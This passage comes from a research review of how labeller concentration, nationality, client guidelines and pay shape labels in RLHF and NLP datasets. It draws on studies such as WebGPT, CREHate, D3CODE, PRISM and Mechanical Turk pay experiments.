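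Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI did better because its work was less concentrated and because it was much larger. Three datasets are too few to separate these explanations, but concentration alone probably doesn't explain the results. CommonsenseQA was slightly more concentrated than OpenBookQA, yet its results with new writers improved in some cases and worsened in others. It also had twice as many examples.

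The effect looks smaller when labellers choose between two answers than when they write questions, since a choice reveals much less about the person making it. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT reward models predicted choices with 72.4% accuracy (±0.4 points) for labellers in their training data and 69.6% (±0.9 points) for new labellers. The 2.8-point drop is probably real, but it is only about an eighth of the models' advantage over guessing.

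Each round of that test left out about eight of the 40 or so labellers. If one or two heavy contributors had dominated the training data and judged differently from everyone else, accuracy should have fallen sharply in the round that left them out. But OpenAI published only the average over the five rounds, which could hide one bad round, and did not publish each labeller's share of the work.

A test like this also misses any bias the whole team shares. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that if the test labellers come from the same pool as the training labellers, a reward model that has learned that pool's bias will look accurate.

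In some preference data, such as that from Anthropic's 2022 projects, the person who chose between two answers had also written the user's side of the conversation. A reward model trained on such data might recognise a heavy contributor's style, as BERT recognised the CommonsenseQA writers, and learn that person's preferences. InstructGPT's labellers also wrote some of their prompts, but many came from customers, so OpenAI's result is weak evidence about datasets where workers wrote all the prompts.

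### Do heavy contributors work differently?

The few people who made most of the attempts in Anthropic's red-teaming project could have distorted its findings, and some participants were much better than others at provoking harmful answers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) therefore repeats the analysis with a regression that gives each participant a separate baseline and adjusts for the platform they came from and how harmful their stated plan of attack was. The main results held, including the finding that chatbots trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew larger.

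Random assignment probably limited the bias from heavy contributors. Anthropic assigned participants to chatbots at random, so a skilled attacker tended to raise the success rate against every kind of chatbot, and much of that effect cancelled out when the researchers compared one chatbot with another. The effect does not cancel when a developer trains a model on the pooled data, so the result is weak evidence about whether the dataset itself is representative.

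A regression also cannot restore what heavy contributors left out. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers reused a template, asking for an insulting term that started with a given letter for some group. By changing the group and the letter, they could produce many attacks with little thought. Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so finishing faster raised their hourly earnings. Paying per set encourages workers both to use templates and to complete more sets, so the covariance between template use and share of the work is unlikely to be zero. The dataset probably has too many near-identical insults, though the researchers do not report how many attacks came from templates.

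Hata and colleagues found little sign that heavy contributors to Visual Genome, who had each completed at least 100 tasks, became careless over time. Between the start and end of a worker's time on the job, average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for image descriptions and from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions. Among those who checked other people's answers, agreement with the majority rose from 88.1% to 89.0%.

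The writing did become more repetitive. Hata and colleagues found that the share of unique two-word sequences in a worker's consecutive tasks fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. They classed about 7% of the description writers and 2% of the question writers as doing the minimum, using stock phrases that would fit almost any picture. Such phrases can be true, so an accuracy check will not catch them.

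Steady quality should reassure requesters who worry about fatigue. But it also suggests that a worker's quirks persist while that person keeps labelling, so collecting more of their labels doesn't remove the quirks.

The study compared workers with their earlier selves, but the covariance depends on how heavy contributors differ from occasional ones. The study also measured accuracy by majority vote, and a minority of the checkers cast most of the votes, so a standard that the heavy contributors shared would have counted as correct. This hardly matters for simple facts about a picture, since the researchers' own verdicts on 1,000 items matched the votes 98.2% of the time. Ratings of rudeness would have no such facts to check the votes against.

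Long exposure could have a stronger effect when the material is distressing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that labellers under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support, and that this preference grows with the amount of disturbing content they have seen. If so, the heaviest contributors would usually have the largest offsets, all in the same direction. This is one of the few proposals that would let concentration predict which way a dataset leans, but it is a hypothesis, because they had no data from labellers.

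Their calculation shows why averaging would not remove such a shift. Suppose strain affects 20% of the labels and makes a labeller 15 percentage points more likely to choose the supportive answer. A pair of answers that would otherwise split labellers evenly will then split them 53 to 47, however many labels the developer collects.

Shared working conditions can also shrink the effective number of labellers when everyone does the same amount of work. Suppose labellers work in equal groups of *n* people, perhaps one group to a vendor's office, and the judgements of people in the same group have a correlation of *ρ*. If each person supplies one label, then

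*N*(effective) = *N* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 labellers in groups of 200. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective number of labellers is about 48. The correlation is illustrative, and they know of no direct measurement of it among RLHF labellers. If the real correlation were anywhere near 0.1, the choice of vendor could matter more than the habits of any one heavy contributor.

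### Caps, weights and separate test labellers

The simplest remedy is to cap how much of the work one person can do. If nobody does more than a fraction *c* of it, the effective number of labellers is at least 1/*c*, provided their offsets are independent. A 2% cap on WebGPT would have guaranteed at least 50 effective labellers, instead of 18 or fewer. In the rudeness example, the typical miss would fall from at least 2.4 points to at most 1.4.

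Such a cap would still have allowed each WebGPT contractor about 100 hours of work, which is plenty of practice. But the other 51 contractors would have had to average about 90 hours each instead of 50, or OpenAI would have had to recruit and train more people.

Small academic studies often limit each person's work much more tightly. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gave each annotator 20 items, which took 35 minutes on average. *Impact of annotation modality on label quality and model performance* (2022) set a limit of about 45 minutes per person, and needed 48 people to judge 659 possible instances of laughter. With a 45-minute limit per person, WebGPT would have needed about 4,800 people for its 21,500 comparisons, and each would first have needed a paid trial lasting a few hours, which is longer than the work itself.

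A cap on how many items each worker can label wastes more skill when the task takes longer to learn. In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), the early phase of an annotator's work lasted only about 25 tweets. Visual Genome's checkers became about 25% faster with practice, from 4.5 seconds an item to under 3.4, but hardly more accurate. For simple tasks like these, a cap of a few hundred items would slow the work somewhat and reduce quality very little.

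Practice and discussion seem more valuable on subtle questions. For *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), annotators trained as a group and met weekly to discuss examples. Their agreement score was on average 0.248 higher than that of crowd workers who had labelled similar data from a template, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. That is a large improvement, but higher agreement is ambiguous evidence of quality. People who discuss examples every week may understand the task better, or they may have adopted one another's standards. In the second case, their offsets are no longer independent, which reduces the effective number of labellers.

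Spreading the work across more annotators can also make training harder. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes an experiment on simulated robot-control tasks that increased the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of preference pairs fixed. Several reward models did worse with the larger pool, apparently because they used a single score to fit conflicting standards. The performance of a model designed to route different kinds of preference to different components stayed about the same. The better results with ten annotators don't show that those ten were more representative, since they may only have been easier to imitate.

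Reweighting keeps every label but changes how much it counts. Giving each labeller's ratings the same total weight removes the covariance term. In the rudeness example with WebGPT's shares and 20,000 ratings, this would cut the typical miss from 2.4 points to 1.3. It would add almost no noise, since even the occasional contributors would have supplied nearly 200 ratings each.

Giving every worker equal weight would be a mistake in an open crowd, where many people stay for only a day. A careless visitor who rated three answers would have as much influence as someone who had carefully rated 5,000. Capping the heaviest contributors' weight seems a better compromise. But a developer can only reweight what people have already written, so checking new submissions for variety, as Hata and colleagues recommend, or paying by the hour would do more to reduce the use of templates.

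A developer can also compare each labeller only with themselves. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to judge how strongly a labeller prefers one answer, but compares times only within the same labeller's work, so a habitually slow labeller is not mistaken for an undecided one. This corrects for differences in pace, but not for a labeller's tendency to favour long answers.

Geva and colleagues recommend using different labellers for the test data and the training data. This reveals a dependence on particular people but does not remove it. Holding out WebGPT's five busiest contractors would have removed half of the training data, while holding out five of the others would have removed about 5%. Testing on minor contributors is also informative, since it exposed the problem in OpenBookQA.

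Both reweighting and separate test sets require a record of who supplied each label. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the RLHF datasets open to researchers do not reliably include one. Academic reporting standards do not solve this problem either. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check how 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025 reported 2,667 annotation tasks. The details they expect for every task include the numbers of annotators and items, but not each person's share of the work, so a paper could report all of these details without showing whether one person did half the labelling.

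The most direct way to test whether heavy contributors lean one way would be to have everyone label the same items. OpenAI did something close to this for WebGPT. Nakano and colleagues completed about 100 comparison tasks themselves, gave the same tasks to all their labellers, and monitored how often the answers matched. In the rudeness example, 100 shared items would measure each person's offset to within about 2 points (20 divided by the square root of 100), which is precise enough when offsets scatter by 10. The developer could then compare the simple average of the offsets with an average weighted by each person's share of the work. The difference would estimate the size and direction of the shift before training began. For WebGPT, OpenAI published an overall agreement rate of 74% between researchers and labellers, but no separate figure for the five people who did half the work.

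## Do workers from different countries give different labels?

People in different countries give different labels to the same text on average, but the differences between individuals within a country are much larger. The gap between countries can still harm a dataset more, because averaging over many labellers reduces individual differences but not a difference that most people in a country share.

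To measure how labels differ by country, researchers need people in several countries to judge the same items. If Kenyans label Kenyan comments and Americans label American ones, their labels may differ only because the comments differ.

### Hate speech in five countries

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) presents CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts labelled by 1,061 people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Each post received five labels from each country, either hate or not hate, and the majority became that country's label for the post.

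All five countries reached the same verdict on only 56.2% of the posts. But each country's panel had only five people, and two panels that small would often disagree even if they came from the same town. To allow for this, the researchers repeatedly drew two mixed-nationality panels of five from the 25 people who had judged each post. The mixed panels agreed on about 81% of posts, while pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average. So about 19 of the roughly 21 percentage points of disagreement between countries also appeared between mixed panels. The remaining two points probably understate the effect of nationality a little, since two panels from the same country should agree slightly more often than two mixed ones.

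Some pairs of countries disagreed much more than average. Singapore and South Africa agreed on only 74.0% of posts, while Australia and Britain agreed on 83.7%, more than the mixed panels did. Chance cannot explain a gap that wide, because agreement between mixed panels was rarely more than a point or two from 81%. Singapore's unusual labels may partly reflect who uses Tictag, the local platform where Lee and colleagues recruited their Singaporeans. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk and everyone else through the research site Prolific.

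People within each country also disagreed a great deal. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, agreement ranged from 0.34 in Singapore to 0.46 in the United States.

The researchers took 980 posts from an existing, mostly American collection and gathered the other 600 from discussions in the other four countries. Countries agreed less on the local posts (76.2%) than on those from the existing collection (80.5%). One post contained a British slur for Travellers, and every country's panel except Australia's called it hate. Two of the researchers examined 400 of the 692 posts on which the countries disagreed. They found that the most common cause was sarcasm, which leads to label errors when labellers miss it, followed by personal views on divisive topics, where the disagreement reflects different values.

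In eight of the ten country pairs, one country called significantly more posts hateful than the other. The disagreement rate alone can't show this bias, because two countries could disagree on 26% of posts and still call the same number hateful, if each was stricter on half of the disputed posts.

### Offensiveness in 21 countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger experiment that covers more of the places where labellers live. In it, 4,309 people in 21 countries rated the offensiveness of 4,554 English social-media comments. Each comment received ratings from at least three people in each of eight world regions. The researchers recruited participants through a survey panel, with quotas for age and gender, and accepted only people who said their English was very good. The participants were not professional labellers, but the design makes it easier to separate the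 effects of nationality from those of age or gender.

The same team had already analysed the ratings in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023). Assuming the five-point scale runs from 0 to 4, the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, compared with 0.80 in both Oceania and a group of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly.

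Differences between individuals were much larger. They accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, while countries accounted for 2.9% and regions for 0.7%. Ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 points, so these percentages can be turned into distances on the scale:

typical individual offset ≈ 1.3 × √0.395 ≈ 0.8 points

typical country and region offset ≈ 1.3 × √0.036 ≈ 0.25 points

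A typical person was thus about three times as far from their country's norm as the country was from the overall average. But when a team averages the labels of *N* equally weighted people from one country, the offset due to individual differences falls to about 0.8/√*N*, or 0.25 points for 11 people, while the country's offset stays at 0.25. Once a single-country team has more than about 11 effective labellers, its country affects the average label more than the choice of individuals does.

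That threshold of 11 depends on which countries were in the study, and China was an outlier. Its participants' average rating was below 0.6, compared with more than 1.2 in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina. More than two-thirds of the Chinese participants were between 30 and 50, compared with less than half in every other country, so they may have been an unusual group. The regional differences remained when Davani and colleagues left China out, but countries would probably have accounted for less of the variance without it.

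In the experiment, participants in the Arab countries, Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and the group of India and Singapore called more comments offensive than participants in North America, Western Europe, Oceania and East Asia. A developer that moved this work from Ohio to cheaper labour in Nairobi or Delhi might therefore get stricter labels. This evidence is only suggestive, because Kenya was not in the study, and although countries culturally closer to the United States gave lower ratings, the link was statistically significant only when China was excluded.

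Regions did not divide by wealth on individual comments. For example, majorities in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found a complaint about transgender athletes and students offensive, while majorities in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and the two Asian groups did not. Because a region could have as few as three raters, a different panel might easily have reversed some of these verdicts. Still, regions disagreed more about comments that mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion than about other comments, even though the researchers had picked many of the others because earlier labellers had disagreed about them.

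People from the same region agreed with one another only slightly more, if at all, than with people from elsewhere. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, North Americans scored 0.14 with one another and 0.11 with everyone else. For the East Asian group, both figures were 0.09.

### Preferences between chatbot answers

Choosing the better of two chatbot answers is a broader task than rating an insult. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models about subjects of their choice and scored the answers. They had no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so the scores should reflect their own preferences.

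One model ranked seven places lower in popularity among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. But a ranking can exaggerate small gaps. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 participants, the top ten models were about equally popular, so small differences between samples could reorder them. The American and British quotas were at least 300 people each, leaving at most about 900 for the rest of the world, so the samples for individual regions were probably too small to rule out luck.

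Participants also wrote their own prompts, so people in different regions judged different items. Americans, for example, asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. A model that handles abortion badly would get lower ratings in the United States even if people everywhere preferred the same kinds of answers.

Preferences also varied widely within countries. In the American sample, participants usually chose among four answers, and they picked the most popular model's answer only about 45% of the time when it was offered.

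Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2026) avoided the problem of different prompts in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as travel recommendations, and chose between four answers in a local language. One answer was a model's default, and the researchers selected the other three to express opposite values or a balance between them, for example religious tradition against secular reason, or personal freedom against economic and physical security.

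In all five countries, the typical person's choices were close to the balanced position, and a substantial share of people leaned towards each combination of values. An American who wants religious consolation from a chatbot may therefore have more in common with many Indians or Brazilians than with a secular neighbour. Translation adds some uncertainty, because an answer can sound more pious or more blunt in Hindi than in English.

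The same project paid 3,603 annotators in these countries between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education, and published their 233,319 comparisons as the Community Alignment dataset. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can compare disagreement within and between countries on the same prompts. A few heavy contributors are unlikely to distort the results, because the median annotator made 67 comparisons and the mean was about 65. If a few workers had done far more than the rest, the mean would be well above the median.

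A third set of preferences shows almost no national gap. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), 550 people judged 2,262 dilemmas, with ten people on each. In one, a manager who fears layoffs as much as the team does must decide whether to admit it. The paper reports how often people chose the option that showed a trait such as empathy or impulsiveness. Raters from England, from the United States and from all other countries combined each chose the empathetic option 42% of the time. The largest gap between nationalities was four percentage points, on regulating one's emotions. Age sometimes made more difference. People under 35 chose the empathetic option 47% of the time, and those aged 45 to 54 chose it 41% of the time.

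This is good evidence that English and American raters have similar averages, which fits the high agreement between Britain and the United States in CREHate. It is weak evidence about India or Kenya, because all other nationalities together supplied only about 7% of the ratings. Two countries with equal averages could also still disagree, for example by favouring empathy equally often but in different dilemmas.

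### Why does a labeller's background predict so little?

If nationality, age and gender affect labels, a model given these facts about a person should predict that person's answers better. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this with 5,002 Americans who had rated online comments for toxicity. Their model learned a separate pattern for each person. The researchers then added components shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. Predictions did not improve significantly, and assigning people to groups at random worked just as well.

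Demographics were unlikely to add much in that test, because the model already had examples of each person's labels. Someone who knows that Maria marks most swearing as toxic learns little more about how she labels from hearing that she is 40. Demographics should be more useful for people whose labels the model hasn't seen.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets on matters such as politeness, offensiveness and the safety of chatbot conversations, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 people. They trained the language model Llama 3 to predict each person's labels, then tested it both on people in the training data and on new people. For people in the training data, adding their gender, age, race and education to the text improved predictions a little, but adding a code that identified each person helped much more. For new people, adding demographics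 to the text made almost no difference. Most of the gain from demographics in the first group came from people with a unique combination of attributes. If only one labeller is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, for example, that description identifies her just as a code would.

Neither study tested nationality, but a similar result for it would be compatible with the gaps in the offensiveness experiment. Country and region together explained 3.6% of the variance there, so knowing them would reduce the typical error in predicting a single rating by less than 2% (1 − √0.964). Few prediction experiments would detect such a small gain. Small differences can still add up over a whole dataset, just as a coin that lands heads 54% of the time is hardly easier to call than a fair one but produces about 400 extra heads in 10,000 tosses.

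A developer might do better to ask labellers about their values than about their country. Davani and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire on moral concerns. People who scored one point above their country's average on care for others, on a scale from 1 to 5, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. Countries' average care scores had no significant effect, but the study covered only 21 countries, so the test could easily have missed one.

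People with similar moral outlooks did not reliably judge alike either. In D3CODE, members of one of the six moral groups agreed with one another more than people from any one region did. Members of another group, who attached the least importance to most of the moral concerns, agreed with outsiders more than with one another.

### How far would a change of countries move a dataset?

Suppose labellers in country A call 50% of comments offensive and labellers in country B call 42% of the same comments offensive. If country A supplies a share *w* of the labels and country B supplies the rest, the dataset's rate is

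rate = *w* × 50% + (1 − *w*) × 42%

With a 20% share for country A, the rate is 43.6%. If its share rises to 60%, the rate becomes 46.8%. The dataset has moved by 3.2 points, which is the change in share multiplied by the gap between the countries:

shift = change in share × gap = 0.40 × 8 points = 3.2 points

The same calculation gives a sense of scale for the measured gaps:

| Comparison | Gap | Shift if one side's share of the labels rises by 40 points |
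|---|---|---|
| England and the United States, regulating emotions (Taubenfeld and colleagues) | 4 percentage points | 1.6 percentage points |
| Arab countries and East Asia, offensiveness from 0 to 4 (Davani and colleagues) | 0.39 scale points | 0.16 scale points |
| Singapore and South Africa, hate speech (Lee and colleagues) | at most 26 percentage points | at most 10.4 percentage points |

The last row is an upper limit, and the real figure is unlikely to be close to it. The two countries disagreed on 26% of posts, so the gap would be 26 points only if the same country had been stricter in every disagreement.

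Shares can change by this much for reasons as trivial as the time of day. On Mechanical Turk, Americans made up about 45% of the workers at one hour and 90% at another. With an 8-point gap between Americans and everyone else, a requester could have shifted the labels in a quickly finished dataset by 3.6 points by posting the job in the evening instead of the morning.

Majority voting changes these figures because it amplifies small differences on contested items and shrinks them on clear ones. If each labeller has a 50% chance of calling a comment offensive, the majority of a five-person panel also has a 50% chance of doing so. If a change of countries raises each labeller's chance by 3.2 points, the panel's chance rises by 6 points. For a comment that 90% of labellers already call offensive, the same change raises the panel's chance by only 0.6 points. A change in the workforce would therefore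 mainly affect the labels on contested comments.

### GoEmotions

In 2020, Google researchers published GoEmotions, a collection of about 58,000 Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. All the raters were English speakers in India, while most Reddit users are in the United States. The labels therefore fully reflect any difference between how Indians and Americans read the comments.

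Surge AI, the vendor that supplied most of WebGPT's contractors, later claimed that about 30% of the labels were wrong. It blamed much of this on raters who did not know American slang and references. Surge AI sells the services of other labellers, so it had a commercial interest in finding fault with these raters.

The explanation is plausible, because sarcasm was the most common reason for disagreement between countries in CREHate, and it is common on Reddit. But even if 30% of the labels are wrong, the raters' location may not have caused all the errors. Choosing between 28 categories for a short comment, without the conversation around it, is hard for anyone. If Americans doing the same job had got 20% wrong, location would explain ten of the 30 percentage points. Without such a comparison group, it is impossible to tell from Surge AI's figure how many of the errors were due to location.

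Some of the supposed errors may not be errors. A rater who reads an affectionate insult as anger has misunderstood it, but one who labels a mild complaint "annoyance" when a reviewer would have chosen "disapproval" may draw the line between the two labels in a different place.

Labellers who rarely report confusion may still misunderstand what they read. Davani and colleagues gave raters the option "I do not understand this message". North Americans chose it about 6% of the time, participants in India and Singapore 4%, and those in sub-Saharan Africa 2%. The groups outside North America may have understood more, but people who misread an idiom often do not notice, and some may have been reluctant to admit confusion in a test of their English. A low rate of such reports is therefore not good evidence that foreign labellers understood everything.

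### Do clients' guidelines outweigh workers' views?

Milagros Miceli, Julián Posada and their co-authors think that researchers studying bias in labels should focus on clients' power over workers more than on workers' backgrounds. Clients choose the categories, write the instructions and check the results, and workers who depend on the income learn to give the answers the client wants. On this view, a Venezuelan worker's labels mostly record the client's opinions.

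Quality checks can hide differences between countries even if the instructions never mention the disputed point. Suppose 60% of labellers in one country and 40% in another would call a certain kind of joke offensive. The client thinks it is offensive, uses such jokes as test questions and drops everyone who answers differently. More labellers pass in the first country, but all those who remain in either country call the joke offensive, so the labels don't show the 20-point gap in opinion.

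The cross-country studies avoided screening out workers for disagreeing with a client's answers. Davani and colleagues tested participants only on plainly harmless comments, such as a polite request for more detail, which removed careless people without removing dissenters. The gaps they found between countries are probably larger than those in commercial projects that test workers against the client's own answers.

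Davani and colleagues also gave half of their participants a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language, while the other half relied on their own. The statistic for differences between regions was 18.95 without the definition and 15.22 with it, so the regions moved closer together but still differed significantly. The definition covered only the top of the scale, so participants still had to decide for themselves what was slightly offensive. A long manual with examples would presumably narrow the gap further.

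Examples help labellers only if they cover the difficult cases. Lee and colleagues gave their participants definitions of hate speech and sample posts, but they chose samples on which all five countries had agreed in a pilot. The samples therefore offered little help with the posts on which the countries later disagreed.

Guidelines determine labels more fully in some tasks than in others. For *GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), three annotators each in India, Kenya and Nigeria labelled 3,200 YouTube comments associated with their own country. They first decided whether a comment referred to gender, and then whether it did so negatively, positively or neutrally. The researchers gave all three panels the same guidelines and made some value judgements in them in advance. For instance, a compliment based on a stereotype counted as negative, however friendly its tone. An annotator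 who took the compliment as sincere praise had to record the researchers' view instead, much as Miceli and Posada would expect.

The guidelines left more room for interpretation on the second question, the comment's attitude. In the Nigerian panel, agreement was 0.54 on whether a comment mentioned gender and 0.49 on its attitude, and in the Kenyan panel it fell from 0.79 to 0.72. The Indian panel agreed slightly more on attitude, at 0.83 against 0.80. The Nigerians also failed to reach a majority on the attitude of 18.9% of the comments they had classed as being about gender, compared with 3.1% for the Kenyans and 1.0% for the Indians. Phrases such as "man must hustle" can be read as a description, a stereotype or encouragement. With three people per panel and different comments in each country, these figures are weak evidence about Nigerians in general, but they do show that one panel can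 disagree far more than another when both use the same guidelines.

Even labelling objects can leave room for personal choice. *A Labeling Task Design for Supporting Algorithmic Needs* (You, Park and colleagues, 2022) reports on a three-month study of 75 labellers in South Korea, who marked objects and actions in television clips using 1,763 categories. They had to add at least six labels to each clip but could decide what to label. The guidelines did not cover every case, so team leaders collected questions and shared the answers.

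You et al. found that labelling tendencies varied with workers' backgrounds. The workers included older people, people with disabilities and North Korean defectors. But many worked in separate organisations that recruited from particular groups, and each organisation had its own managers and group chat. A habit that looks like a trait of older workers could therefore have started with one manager's advice.

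For a well-defined category, a client can largely replace the labellers' judgement with its own by writing rules and checking that people follow them. But when labellers choose which of two answers is more comforting, or which joke is funnier, the client either accepts their taste or supplies its own, in which case it hardly needs them.

Clients can also restrict what labellers express by choosing the answers on offer. Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four answers to everyday requests. Averaged across models, only 15% of the sets generated in the usual way included an answer that expressed traditional values, compared with 60% when the researchers asked a model for four answers with diverse values. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, and all four answers offer secular advice. A devout labeller in India and an atheist in France may then pick the same answer and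 appear to agree in the dataset.

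## Does low pay cause labelling errors?

Low pay could make labels worse in several ways. People may take less care over a badly paid task, careful people may refuse it, and workers paid a fixed amount per task earn more per hour by rushing. A raise might make people more careful, but those paid per task would still have a reason to hurry.

### Do people take less care when they earn less?

Some workers think low pay causes labelling errors. One respondent in *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* said that people on the platform aim for a decent hourly wage and will probably rush a task that underpays. The experimental evidence for this is less consistent.

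In 2009, Mason and Watts published an experiment in which people put shuffled traffic-camera pictures, taken two seconds apart, back in order. According to The Penn Gazette's report on a lecture by Watts, each person got one of three rates of pay without knowing there were others. People on higher rates did more work but were not measurably more accurate. They also thought the task was worth more, so they may not have felt better paid than the rest.

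Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig (2015) compared the internal consistency of survey answers, meaning whether a person answers related questions in similar ways, from workers in the United States and in India, where the same dollars buy more. According to *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research*, pay made no significant difference among Americans. Among Indians, consistency rose when pay went above the local minimum wage and fell when it went far above it, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. Internal consistency is a weak substitute for accuracy, since someone who misunderstands every question in the same way will score well.

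Low pay did change other behaviour. In *How to Minimize Dropout Rate on Mechanical Turk*, Litman examined 30 studies and found that workers on low rates abandoned more surveys and spent less time on each question. *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* found that pay affected satisfaction and dropout but not performance, and suggested that fear of rejection kept quality up even at very low rates. But researchers can judge only the work people hand in. If the least careful workers are also the quickest to leave a badly paid task, their departure would hide some of the effect of low pay on quality.

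Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that more money did improve some work. They planted 20 spelling mistakes in an article and offered American workers on Mechanical Turk 50 cents to find them. After accepting the task, some of the 1,000 participants learned that they would get an extra dollar whatever they did. These workers found 1.3 more mistakes on average than people who earned only the 50 cents. Another group could earn the extra dollar only by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. This group also found 1.3 more mistakes on average, but cost 97 cents a person instead of $1.50.

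The researchers then removed the fear of rejection by telling some workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee their pay. Among those with no bonus, this lowered the average number of mistakes found by 1.5, slightly more than tripling the pay had raised it. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers usually don't know how good their work must be to escape rejection, and try harder when they have more to lose. Mason and Watts gave their workers extra instructions, which may have made the standard clear and so reduced the effect of pay.

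Extra pay also improves accuracy only on tasks where extra effort does. In the proofreading task, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found. In two other tasks, copying out handwriting and transcribing heavily accented speech, people who spent longer were no more accurate, and a dollar bonus didn't significantly improve accuracy. The handwriting task left little room for improvement, because workers already got 95% of it right. But they got only 75% of the accented speech right, and the bonus still didn't help. A labeller who doesn't know an American idiom is in much the same position, because higher pay won't teach them what it means.

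### Does low pay attract worse workers?

Advertising a higher rate may attract different people as well as more careful ones. Robertson and Yoon (2019), in *You Get What You Pay For*, posted the same ten maths and logic questions four times at different rates and kept the first 250 American respondents each time. People who saw an offer of 50 cents got about 5.2 questions right, and those who saw $1.50 got about 0.75 more.

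Everyone knew the pay before accepting, so the better-paid group could have done better because higher pay made people try harder, because it attracted better workers, or both. Both groups spent between six and a half and seven minutes on the questions, so the better-paid group did not do better by working longer. Robertson and Yoon think higher base pay made people read more attentively. Higher pay attracting better workers would also explain the result, although the $1.50 version took slightly longer to fill than the 50-cent one, and a rush of new applicants would probably have filled it faster.

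Another experiment by Ho and colleagues comes closer to testing whether higher advertised pay attracts better workers. Workers looked at 20 pairs of pictures and judged whether each pair was identical. One group saw an advertised rate of $1.50. Another saw 50 cents, and learned only after accepting that they would get a further dollar. Both groups earned the same, so if the higher rate had attracted better workers, the first group should have scored higher. The researchers found no significant difference. But everyone had already signed up to hear about the researchers' tasks, and similar numbers finished under each offer, so the advertised rate had little chance to change who took part.

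Pay may matter more on an open platform. *Creation of Reliable Relevance Judgments in Information Retrieval Systems Evaluation Experimentation*, a review of research on crowd workers who judge search results, describes work in which higher pay attracted more qualified people and lower pay attracted more sloppy ones. Higher pay sometimes attracted dishonest workers too, so well-paid work still needs checking. Robertson and Yoon worried that their higher rates might tempt foreigners to pose as Americans, so they used Mechanical Turk's location filter.

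### Pay per task and speed

The way a requester pays can change the labels even when hourly earnings are similar. Mao, Kamar and colleagues, in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, showed workers graphs of a star's brightness and asked them to draw boxes around brief dips, which can mean that a planet has passed in front of the star. The researchers had added artificial dips to some of the graphs, so they could check the answers. They randomly assigned 356 workers to earn money by the graph, by the box or by the minute:

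| Pay | Hourly earnings | Seconds per graph | Boxes per graph | Boxes that marked a real dip | Dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 cents a graph | $5.58 | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| 2.0 cents a box | $4.80 | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| 8 cents a minute | $4.80 | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |

Workers paid by the minute spent over 60% longer on each graph than workers paid by the graph. They found more of the dips and made fewer false claims. They were also idle more of the time (15% against 10%), and each graph cost the researchers about 4.6 cents instead of 3.3. Whether the extra accuracy is worth 40% more money depends on the dataset, because the same budget would buy more labels per graph at the lower price.

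Paying by the box biased the labels towards more planets, which is worse than adding random noise. Mao and colleagues had suspected that people might "see" more dips without being consciously dishonest, since many of the graphs were ambiguous. Similarly, a developer who paid for each rule violation found in a set of chatbot answers would probably get too many reported. Unlike most effects of pay, the direction of this bias can be predicted from the contract, without knowing who the workers are.

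Paying per task can also lower hourly pay by accident. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one type of model took longer to respond, so workers finished fewer conversations an hour. Anthropic raised the rate after workers pointed this out. The researchers also found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour.

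An hourly wage does not remove the pressure to rush if the employer sets a time for each task. In the survey by the Communications Workers of America and TechEquity, more than half of the American data workers with an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short for accurate work, even though they earned far more than most people on Mechanical Turk.

### Training and instructions

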